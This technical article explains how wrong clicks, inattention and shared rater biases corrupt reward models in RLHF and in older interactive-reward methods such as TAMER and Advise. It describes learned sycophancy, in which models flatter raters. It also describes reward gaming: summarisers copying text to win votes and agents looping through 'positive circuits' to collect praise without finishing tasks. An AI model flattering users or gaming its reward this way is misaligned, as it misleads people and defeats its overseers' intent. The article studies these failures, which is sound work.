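# Errors in human feedback used as reward: wrong signs, inattention and rater bias

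## What is an approval signal, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An approval signal is a person's positive or negative response to something a machine has done, recorded as a number or a click. Engineers train machines on these signals when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a polite tone or a useful summary. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was used early on for control problems and video games, and became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. The signals contain mistakes because people press the wrong button, look away, or favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The training procedure still treats their clicks as reward.

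### Reward, approval and preference

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the learner observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that links states to actions. It then receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to increase its total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat begins by switching at random and, over many attempts, learns to heat the room when it is cold. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward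 ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

The thermostat's reward is a task reward, which means that the task defines it and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose instead that someone sits in the room and calls out "good" or "bad". *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) classes this as evaluative feedback, a judgment of how well the machine is doing, rather than instructive feedback, such as a demonstration of what to do. A person who gives evaluative feedback in real time is called a trainer. In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the computer learns a human reward model, which predicts the trainer's approval of each action, and uses those predictions to choose its actions. If the task also has its own reward, the designer has to decide how much weight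 to give approval relative to that reward.

The other common form of feedback is the preference label, a record that a rater judged one output better than another. The rater is usually a paid labeller who reads stored outputs at their own pace. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that comparisons have become so common that many people now take RLHF to mean only learning from preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project, first asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10. The team switched to asking which of four texts was best because two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and marks drifted during training as people got used to the model's changing output.

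### From preference labels to a trained language model

A newly built language model only continues text. Developers first train it on example questions and answers until it replies like an assistant; this starting version is ρ in the formulas below. They then collect preference labels, train a second model to predict them, and use that model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts for the scoring model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers now add many other steps, including training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

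The scoring model, or reward model, rests on an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

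To fit the scores, developers alter a language model to output a single number and train it to minimize the average of a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all the labels. Suppose the model currently scores A two points above B. A label for A has a loss of 0.13 and widens the gap slightly, while a label for B has a loss of 2.13 and narrows the gap about seven times as strongly. With many labels on the same pair, these effects balance when σ of the gap equals the share of labels for A, so 88 labels for A and 12 for B leave the gap at about two points. The fitted gap reflects how the raters split, whatever the cause.

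In the last step the prompt plays the part of the state, the complete answer is the action, and r is the reward. One answer makes up the whole episode, so there is usually nothing to discount and γ is 1. Training on the score alone goes badly, however. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded cheerful continuations of a story and put no other restraint on the model, it produced strings of happy words without grammar. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting version. If π is the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

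E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖ρ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the answers y that π produces. A large coefficient β keeps the model close to where it began. A small one leaves it freer to pursue the score.

This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, no shift of probability from one answer to another can raise the total, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)) must come out the same for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states for a learned reward:

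π(y) ∝ ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the starting model would give two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward, the same team found a significant gap after two million sampled texts, though longer training closed most of it. The formula still shows why errors in the labels matter so much, because the r in the exponent is the fitted score, including any mistakes that raters have put into it.

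### Sign errors, inattention and bias

A sign error is approval recorded as disapproval, or the reverse. For example, a diner who enjoyed the meal might tick 1 on a card where 5 is the top mark. In preference data, a labeller might mean to choose A but click B. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a given label is reversed in this way.

Inattention covers feedback that is missing, late, random or based on a shortcut because the rater did not examine the behaviour. If a parent calls a child's drawing "lovely" without looking up from the phone, the praise is not evidence that the drawing is lovely, although it may well be.

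A rater bias is a consistent lean towards something other than the quality being judged. For example, a teacher may give neat handwriting better marks than it deserves, even while reading every page carefully and recording exactly the mark intended. Lambert describes several such biases in preference labels. Raters put too much weight on an answer's opening words, and they favour long answers and certain formatting. They also like answers that agree with or flatter them, which can teach a model to do so at the expense of accuracy or good advice, a tendency called sycophancy.

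A single click rarely shows which kind of error produced it. If a labeller chooses a long, mistaken answer over a short, correct one, they may have clicked the wrong button, skimmed both answers and guessed, or read both closely and been impressed by the length. The stored record is the same in each case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists what an analyst typically has: the prompt, the two answers, the label, often a time stamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. The data usually don't include how tired or distressed the rater was, or what they had been reading beforehand. Metz and colleagues suggest treating feedback as a measurement that depends on the rater's knowledge and exhaustion and on the interface, as well as on the machine's behaviour. On that view, a click is an uncalibrated measurement, since nobody has established how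 much each of these factors affects it.

Some labels that look wrong are honest disagreements. A labeller may have to choose between a summary that is accurate but dull and one that is lively but incomplete. When members of Ziegler's own team picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They knew what they wanted and were trying to be consistent, so it would be a mistake to count all of the remaining 40% as error.

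### Independent and shared error

Adding more raters can compensate for unreliable ones if their mistakes are independent, but not if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 100 raters judge the same pair of answers, and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing the worse one. A majority vote among eleven of them would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority vote among all 100 about nine times in a million. Voting reduces the error because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, so correct choices usually outnumber mistakes.

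Now suppose all 100 raters always choose the longer answer. Whenever the longer answer is worse, all 100 vote for the wrong one. Ten thousand such raters would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that they were right.

A weaker lean can be just as stubborn. Say that the appeal of length gives each rater a 60% chance of error on those pairs, while each still decides separately from the rest. Extra raters then make things worse:

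| Number of raters | Chance of a wrong majority if each errs 30% of the time | Chance of a wrong majority if a shared lean makes each err 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 97% |

Reward models are more exposed to label errors than this table suggests, because they fit the proportions of votes as well as the winner. If careful raters would prefer A 90% of the time and 30% of the labels then flip independently at random, A's share falls to 66%, and the fitted reward gap between A and B shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.7. Collecting more labels will not restore the gap. The model still ranks A above B, which was the purpose of the comparison. But a bias that raters share can put B ahead, or create a gap between two answers of equal quality.

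Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a small bias of this kind would affect the optimal policy. They suppose that stressful working conditions affect 20% of labels and, within those, raise the preference for a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12. Under the optimal policy, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), or about 3.3 if β is 0.1. They offer these figures as an illustration and have not measured the effect in any real system. The same arithmetic applies to any bias of that size, whether it comes from stress or a fondness for long answers.

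A lean, which pushes judgements in one direction, is easily confused with correlation between raters' mistakes. Labellers who work for the same company, under the same instructions and at the same hours, may tend to make the same mistakes on the same days, even if those mistakes favour nothing in particular over time. This correlation makes the average judgement less precise, as if there were fewer raters, but doesn't move it in any one direction. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual survey formula divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF labellers, so the figure of 48 is only a warning against relying on crowd size.

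The same kind of cause can produce independent errors or shared ones. A slip of the finger affects one label, but a badly placed button can mislead everyone who uses the page, and a software fault can reverse every label at once. Errors from bored raters mostly cancel out if the raters click at random, but not if they all adopt the same shortcut. Even bias can cancel out if some raters like long answers and an equal number like short ones. Lindner and El-Assady criticize most methods of learning from people for assuming that raters are noisy but unbiased. The Bradley–Terry model, as ordinarily used, makes this assumption. Collecting more labels works best when raters fit it.

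Ziegler and colleagues probably ran into the other case. They trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and three labellers voted on each comparison. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts, yet the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions had not told labellers to penalise it, which may explain part of the result. But the team thought this could not explain such a strong preference over human writing. They suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, which is a quick way to confirm that it is accurate. They inferred this from the votes, not from watching labellers work. If they were right, taking the majority of three votes offered little protection, and adding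 more labellers with the same habit would not have helped much. For ambiguous tasks like this, they proposed asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction.

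## How are approval and disapproval combined with task reward?

Many tasks have a built-in reward, such as winning a chess game or, for a simulated robot, reaching a destination. For these tasks, a designer can use a trainer's approval to speed up learning and rely on the task reward to correct the trainer's mistakes. A model that learns to summarize news has no such reward and depends entirely on its raters. Whether the task reward does correct a trainer's mistakes depends on where the approval enters the learning procedure. The main experiments on this question date from 2010 to 2013 and used small simulated tasks.

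### Learning from approval alone

In chess, a typical task reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The learner has to work out from that one number which of its moves were good. A person watching can disapprove of a blunder as soon as it happens, because they can see where it leads. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe task reward as poor in information but flawless, because it defines what counts as success. They describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed. Trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

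TAMER, their earlier method, uses only the human signal. The trainer has one button for approval and one for disapproval, and several quick presses count as stronger feedback. The computer attaches each signal to the learner's most recent action. If the task moves faster than about one step per second, the trainer can't react to a single step in time, so the computer spreads the signal over several recent steps. It then fits a model of the human reward, Ĥ(s, a), for action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

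TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, Ĥ, and ignores any approval that later steps might bring. If Ĥ is +1 for turning left and +0.5 for turning right, it turns left, even if turning right would lead to more approval overall. In effect, the discount factor for approval is 0. The reasoning is that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term consequences before pressing the button.

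Knox and Stone had tested TAMER on mountain car, a standard task in which a simulated car is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and must rock back and forth to build up speed. The car loses a point for every time step until it reaches the top. With 19 people as trainers, the TAMER learners quickly did better than learners that used only the task reward, but many of the task-reward learners overtook them after more practice. TAMER+RL is an attempt to keep TAMER's fast early learning without levelling off early.

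### Four ways to use the trainer's model

A TAMER+RL learner also keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total task reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its current policy. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way toward the sum of the reward it just received and its discounted estimate for the next step. This update is the core of SARSA(λ), the learning algorithm used in these experiments.

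Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared four ways of bringing Ĥ into this process. The combination weight w sets how strongly Ĥ counts. (The TAMER papers write it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

| Technique | Rule | What Ĥ affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + wĤ(s, a) | The reward from which the learner estimates Q |
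| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a) | The choice of action and the updates to Q |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a) | The choice of action only |
| Control sharing | With probability min(w, 1), choose the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action only |

Under action biasing, a large difference in task value can outweigh a trainer's mild preference. Under control sharing, the learner instead follows only Ĥ or only its own estimates at each step.

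Knox and Stone had tested eight techniques in 2010 and kept these four. Three of the four that failed changed the learner's Q function at the outset, for instance by starting it as a copy of Ĥ. The 2010 tests also showed that good advice can hurt learning. When all the estimates started at 0, far above any score the car could achieve, every action looked worse once the learner had tried it. The learner tried the trainer's favourite actions first, so those lost value first, and the untried alternatives began to look better. The techniques worked much better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the score of a decent run.

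### The mountain-car and cart-pole experiments

For the 2012 comparison, Knox and Stone reused two people's training records from mountain car. One person's model was the best among the 19 trainers, and the other's was near the middle of the range. They ran each technique at least 40 times, for 500 episodes per run. They also added cart pole, a task in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every step the pole stays near vertical. One of the researchers trained the single Ĥ for this task, and each run lasted 150 episodes.

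A technique counted as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing did so on both tasks, mountain car and cart pole. Q augmentation succeeded on cart pole but collected significantly less reward than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping improved on SARSA(λ) in mountain car but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight tested.

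Choosing the best weight after the fact makes every technique look better than it is, so they also compared the techniques across a range of weights. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. They concluded that a technique does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the updates to Q. Designers usually add a shaping reward to steer the learner towards promising actions. Action biasing does this directly and still lets the learner find out the true value of those actions.

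The techniques ranked the same on two quite different tasks, which gives this conclusion some support. But the experiments used only three trained models, all of them reasonably good, and one learning algorithm. None of them used deliberately corrupted feedback, so they provide little evidence about which technique works best with a bad trainer.

### Letting the trainer's influence fade

In these tests the trainer had finished giving feedback before the learner saw any task reward, so the researchers could reduce w after every episode. In the 2010 experiments, w shrank by 2% each time, which left about 13% of the original weight after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500.

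A fixed schedule is less suitable when the trainer can step in at any time. A trainer might return at episode 300 to correct one bad habit, by which time w would be close to zero. The simultaneous version of TAMER+RL therefore keeps a record of where training has recently taken place. It divides the range of situations into overlapping regions and gives each a trace between 0 and 1. The trace rises while the trainer is teaching in that region and decays when no training is going on. The weight is then

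w = c · (e·f)/‖f‖₁,

where e is the list of traces, f measures how strongly the current situation belongs to each region, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries in f. The fraction is a weighted average of the traces. Knox and Stone give an example in which it is 0.9 in a recently trained region and 0.05 in a distant one. With c = 100, the value they used for action biasing in mountain car, w would be 90 in the trained region and 5 in the other.

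They tested this with action biasing and control sharing, and one of them acted as the trainer. On both tasks, agents using either technique collected more reward than agents using SARSA(λ) alone, whether the trainer started at the beginning or after 20 or 25 episodes. Each condition had only three runs because every run needed its own live training session, and they acknowledge that this is too few to show statistical significance.

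A larger experiment shows that fading can't undo some effects of reward shaping. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared action biasing with reward shaping over 120 training sessions of ten episodes each, with two of the researchers as trainers. Action biasing beat SARSA(λ) whether the trainer began at once or after 20 or 60 episodes. Reward shaping also helped at first, but performance fell sharply within 50 episodes of the trainer's leaving and took about another 100 episodes to recover.

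Knox and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the learner's estimate under reward shaping into total future task reward and total predicted future approval. Because each update uses the learner's own estimate for the next step, predicted approval spreads backwards from later situations to earlier ones. The learner then pursues total future approval, which is a poor guide if each signal was already the trainer's judgement of an action's long-term effect. The problem is worse if trainers praise more than they criticise, since a slower route can then collect more praise. Action biasing instead counts only the predicted approval for the current action.

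### When added approval changes which policy is best

Adding approval to the reward can teach a learner the wrong behaviour even if the trainer never makes a mistake. Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and then back earns a point. Without discounting, the rider can collect more by repeating this forever than by finishing. Klassen also quotes a real experiment from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

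A trainer who says "good" at every move forward and stays silent otherwise would create the same problem. Each "good" is a fair comment on the move, but the rider is rewarded again every time it repeats the same progress.

One solution is to take the 3 points away again whenever the rider moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

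F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A direct ride takes three moves to the last point on the road and then collects the 100, so it earns 97 points without the extra reward and 106 with it. A ride that goes back once and repeats a move earns 95 and 104. The extra reward adds 9 points to both rides because gains and losses of potential along the way cancel out, so riding back and forth no longer earns extra points.

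The general proof compares actions within one state. If the potential is 0 at the end of an episode, the best achievable total after taking action a in state s becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted amount is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. (The bicycle's 9 at the goal only adds 9 to every total.) Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, could then make a worse policy optimal. Other changes may still be harmless in a specific task. For the bicycle, a bonus of 0.1 for each forward move would do no harm, since going forward and back would still lose 1.9 points.

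Approval doesn't usually fit this rule, because trainers judge actions and a potential depends only on states. In 2010, Knox and Stone tried converting approval into a potential by giving each state the highest approval predicted for any action there. Of their eight techniques, this one influenced learning the least. They suggest that trainers' signals mostly contain information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better to be in. Trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which didn't use information about which states are better. The other way to protect the best policy is to gradually reduce w to zero, since the theorem concerns an extra reward that stays fixed.

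The exception helps even less with language models, because if the prompt is the state, a potential adds the same amount to every possible answer and so gives no guidance. Suppose a developer adds a preference score, multiplied by a weight w, to the score from a program that awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a polished wrong answer has a preference score 1.5 points above that of a plain correct one, the wrong answer has the higher total whenever w is above 2/3. Any developer who adds such signals together has to choose weights like w, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings to ChatGPT's other reward signals.

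### When the trainer's model is wrong

Suppose action A is worth 10 points of task reward and action B is worth 9, and the learner has already learned this. The trainer prefers B, and Ĥ is −1 for A and +2 for B.

With action biasing, the learner compares 10 − w for A with 9 + 2w for B, so it picks B, the worse action, as long as w is above 1/3. If w starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls below 1/3 after 55 episodes. If it starts at 100, this takes 283 episodes. The learner then switches back to A immediately, because its estimates of 10 for A and 9 for B never included approval. A learner that had not yet learned A's value would have to try A first.

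The threshold of 1/3 is the difference in task value, 1, divided by the difference in Ĥ, 3. If A were worth 100 points, the learner would follow the same mistaken trainer only while w was above about 30. So for a given strength of approval, as w shrinks, the learner first corrects the mistakes that lose the most task value. Control sharing doesn't do this, because the learner picks B with probability w however much better A is. At w = 0.2, it makes the mistake on a fifth of its visits.

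Under reward shaping, the learner's estimates themselves move to 10 − w for A and 9 + 2w for B. With w = 1, they settle at 9 and 11. If the designer then sets w to zero, the learner still has these estimates, so it still picks B. Each time it picks B, B's estimate drops part of the way towards its true value of 9, but never below A's estimate of 9. If the learner always chose the action with the higher estimate, it would pick B forever. It recovers only by occasionally trying A, which raises A's estimate towards its true value of 10.

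The error also grows with the number of steps that follow. Suppose B leads to ten further steps, each with a predicted approval of +2. With γ = 1, reward shaping adds another 20w to B's estimate, while action biasing still adds only 2w in total.

Q augmentation can correct the error even if w never changes. Its updates compare the sum Q + wĤ with the task reward, so with enough experience of both actions the sum approaches 10 for A and 9 for B. At w = 1, the stored Q values move to 11 and 7, which cancels the trainer's influence. This works because, as Knox and Stone point out, Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to a form of potential-based shaping in which the potential also depends on the action. The cancellation takes time and is exact only if the learner can store a separate value for each action in each state.

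### Approval as evidence about the right action

All four techniques need a weight that converts approval into points. No natural rule determines how many points a "good" is worth, and a weight that suits one task may be useless in another. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by treating approval as evidence about which action is right. Its algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that each signal matches it only with probability C = 1 − ε, where C is the trainer's consistency and ε is the flip rate.

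Suppose that an action has received some approvals and some disapprovals, and let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. If the action is right, each approval has probability C and each disapproval 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities swap. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and a disapproval divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is right is

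C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, each surplus approval multiplies the odds by 4, so three of them give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. With C = 0.6, the multiplier is only 1.5, and three surplus approvals give 77%. With C = 0.5, the probability stays at 50% regardless of the feedback. A designer who assumes C is 0.8 when it is actually 0.6 will expect about one mistake in 65 such cases but get about one in four.

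The algorithm combines this evidence with what the learner has found out from the task. For each action, the learner uses the task rewards so far to estimate the probability that the action is the best one, multiplies this by the probability from the trainer's feedback, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The task rewards so far give A a 30% chance of being better, but A has three more approvals than disapprovals and B has had no feedback. The combined probability for A is 96% if C = 0.8 and 59% if C = 0.6. As the learner gathers more task reward, its own estimate becomes more certain and the same three approvals matter less, so nobody has to set a schedule for reducing their influence.

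Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of the earlier techniques on miniature versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They replaced the trainer with a program that knew the right action in every state and made errors at a chosen rate. The table shows the reward over 300 episodes, scaled so that 0 means no improvement over a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

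| Technique | Pac-Man, perfect feedback on every action | Frogger, perfect feedback on every action | Pac-Man, feedback on half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger, feedback on half of actions, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

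Advise clearly outperformed the other techniques with perfect feedback. With imperfect feedback, it did best in Frogger but worse than action biasing and reward shaping in Pac-Man. The researchers had tuned the other techniques for perfect feedback and kept those settings for imperfect feedback, which put those techniques at a disadvantage.

The older techniques' need for retuning is also part of the argument for Advise. In Pac-Man, action biasing that treated each approval as 1,000 points learned faster than the learner without feedback when 80% of the signals were correct, but far more slowly when only 55% were. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 situations, the older techniques had almost no effect without new settings, while Advise still helped. The value of C depends on the trainer, not the size of the game. But Advise also needed some tuning, because the underlying learner tended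 to settle on an action too early.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with the wrong value of C. The signals were 80% correct and arrived after half of the actions. Assuming 55% made the feedback almost useless, as the formula predicts. Assuming 100% made learning faster, even though Advise then treats a single surplus approval as proof that an action is right. In these games, new signals kept arriving and soon corrected most early mistakes, so it helped to act decisively on the majority. If a situation gets only one signal, a learner that assumes 100% will be certain but wrong a fifth of the time. They warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

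*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a later extension by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, uses a neural network to apply feedback from one situation to similar ones, so the trainer needn't comment on each separately. It also treats the right answer as hidden and infers it from the trainer's button presses. On average it matched or beat the alternatives, again in simulation.

The formula assumes that a trainer's errors are independent, as they are in simulated trainers, but a real trainer may be mistaken about which action is better. If their approvals of the wrong action outnumber their disapprovals by ten, then with C = 0.8 the formula gives odds of about a million to one in that action's favour. More feedback from the same person raises the odds further. A designer can try to estimate C from the trainer's record instead of assuming it, but with a single value of C the formula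 still treats one mistaken belief expressed ten times as ten separate judgements.

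## Why do trainers praise more than they criticise, and what does the learner make of it?

A trainer who judges every action correctly can still mislead a learner, because people don't use praise and criticism the way most algorithms interpret them. Trainers praise more than they criticise, and sometimes they praise an action before it happens. Their silence can mean "fine" or "wrong". They may also praise an action at first and criticise it later because the learner has improved.

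### Teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Participants could only communicate with the robot by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one. The program recorded each message as a number between −1 and +1 and treated it as reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. Participants trained the robot for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task it could then do on its own.

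All but one of the participants succeeded. On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation, that the robot was earning more praise as it improved.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found an even stronger tendency in records from 46 people who had trained TAMER learners to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism in total, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris learners could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers still gave them more praise than criticism. Reward positivity is the degree to which a trainer's praise outweighs their criticism.

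Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. People may also give up on criticism because it seems to have no effect. The algorithm doesn't visibly react to a single signal of either kind, but a robot that carries on after being criticised looks as if it is ignoring its teacher. The researchers could not tell from the study which explanation was right. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) reports that learning can be more efficient and robust if the algorithm interprets positive and negative feedback differently.

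Participants also used the signal to give hints about what to do next. They could attach a message to an object by clicking on it, and the instructions described all messages as feedback. But for eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of these messages were about the object the robot had just used. Fifteen people sent messages about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Praise for an empty bowl makes no sense as a comment on past work, so the researchers took it to mean "pick this up next". The algorithm credited it to whatever the robot had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a separate paper with the same main title, modified the robot to use guidance. In a second user study, this significantly improved several measures of learning.

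### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop of actions that earns more praise than criticism. A learner that finds one may never finish the task, like the cyclist who earned reward by riding back and forth. Positive circuits come from the ordinary habits of trainers, whereas the cyclist's loop came from a faulty reward that its designer had written and could correct.

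In a corridor with the goal 19 steps away, a trainer might give +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^18, and stepping forward and back forever is worth (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²). The table also shows the choice the learner faces one step from the goal.

| γ | From the start: go straight to the goal | From the start: go forward and back forever | One step away: finish | One step away: turn back and keep going back and forth |
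|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 1 | 24.6 |

At γ = 0.99, going back and forth is worth more than finishing, even from the start. At γ = 0.9, finishing is worth more from the start, but one step from the goal the learner can earn 1 by finishing or 2.1 by turning back, so it walks almost to the goal and never reaches it. In this corridor, the learner finishes only if γ is below about 0.82. The trainer could add praise at the goal, but at γ = 0.99 the last step would have to earn more than 24.6, and at γ = 1 no amount would be enough.

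A learner with γ = 0 avoids this problem because it always takes the step that earns the most immediate praise. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects had all discounted future approval more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, where γ is rarely below 0.9. Several had set γ to 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so approval one second away counted only 0.13 times as much as immediate approval. A language model that receives one score for a complete answer can't fall into this kind of loop, because its episode ends with the answer.

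### What happened when γ rose

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on their existing models of 19 mountain-car trainers. For each model, a learner practised for 4,000 episodes with the model's predicted approval as its only reward. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched the learners from five of the models, and each went round roughly the same circuit. Average predicted approval went up as performance went down. But these trainers had taught a learner with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to one that looked further ahead.

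The researchers therefore ran a live study, with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked each participant to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible". The robot moved around a grid of 30 squares, one step every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Its learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, combined TAMER's model of approval with value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every square:

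V(s) = max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. VI-TAMER did this about 40 times per step, so the robot nearly always took the best route for the approval it predicted. If it still failed to reach the water, the likely cause was the goal of maximising approval and not a weak algorithm.

The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a robot with γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or 1, but the difference from γ = 0.7 was not significant.

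Trainers noticed that something was wrong and changed their feedback. All of those whose robot had γ = 0 gave more praise than criticism, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise. One person whose robot had γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Within each group, the trainers with the highest ratio of praise to criticism never got the robot to the water.

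This adaptation seldom removed every circuit. Of the 42 models of approval, 35 (83%) contained at least one, including half of those from people who mostly criticised. A single circuit anywhere on the grid is enough for a model to be counted, and a trainer can't easily check for circuits while watching a robot move. The article's summary gives 86.6%, and Knox and Stone's earlier paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, gives 66.7% for what appears to be the same experiment. The count of 35 out of 42 is the most detailed of these figures.

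### Restarting at the goal

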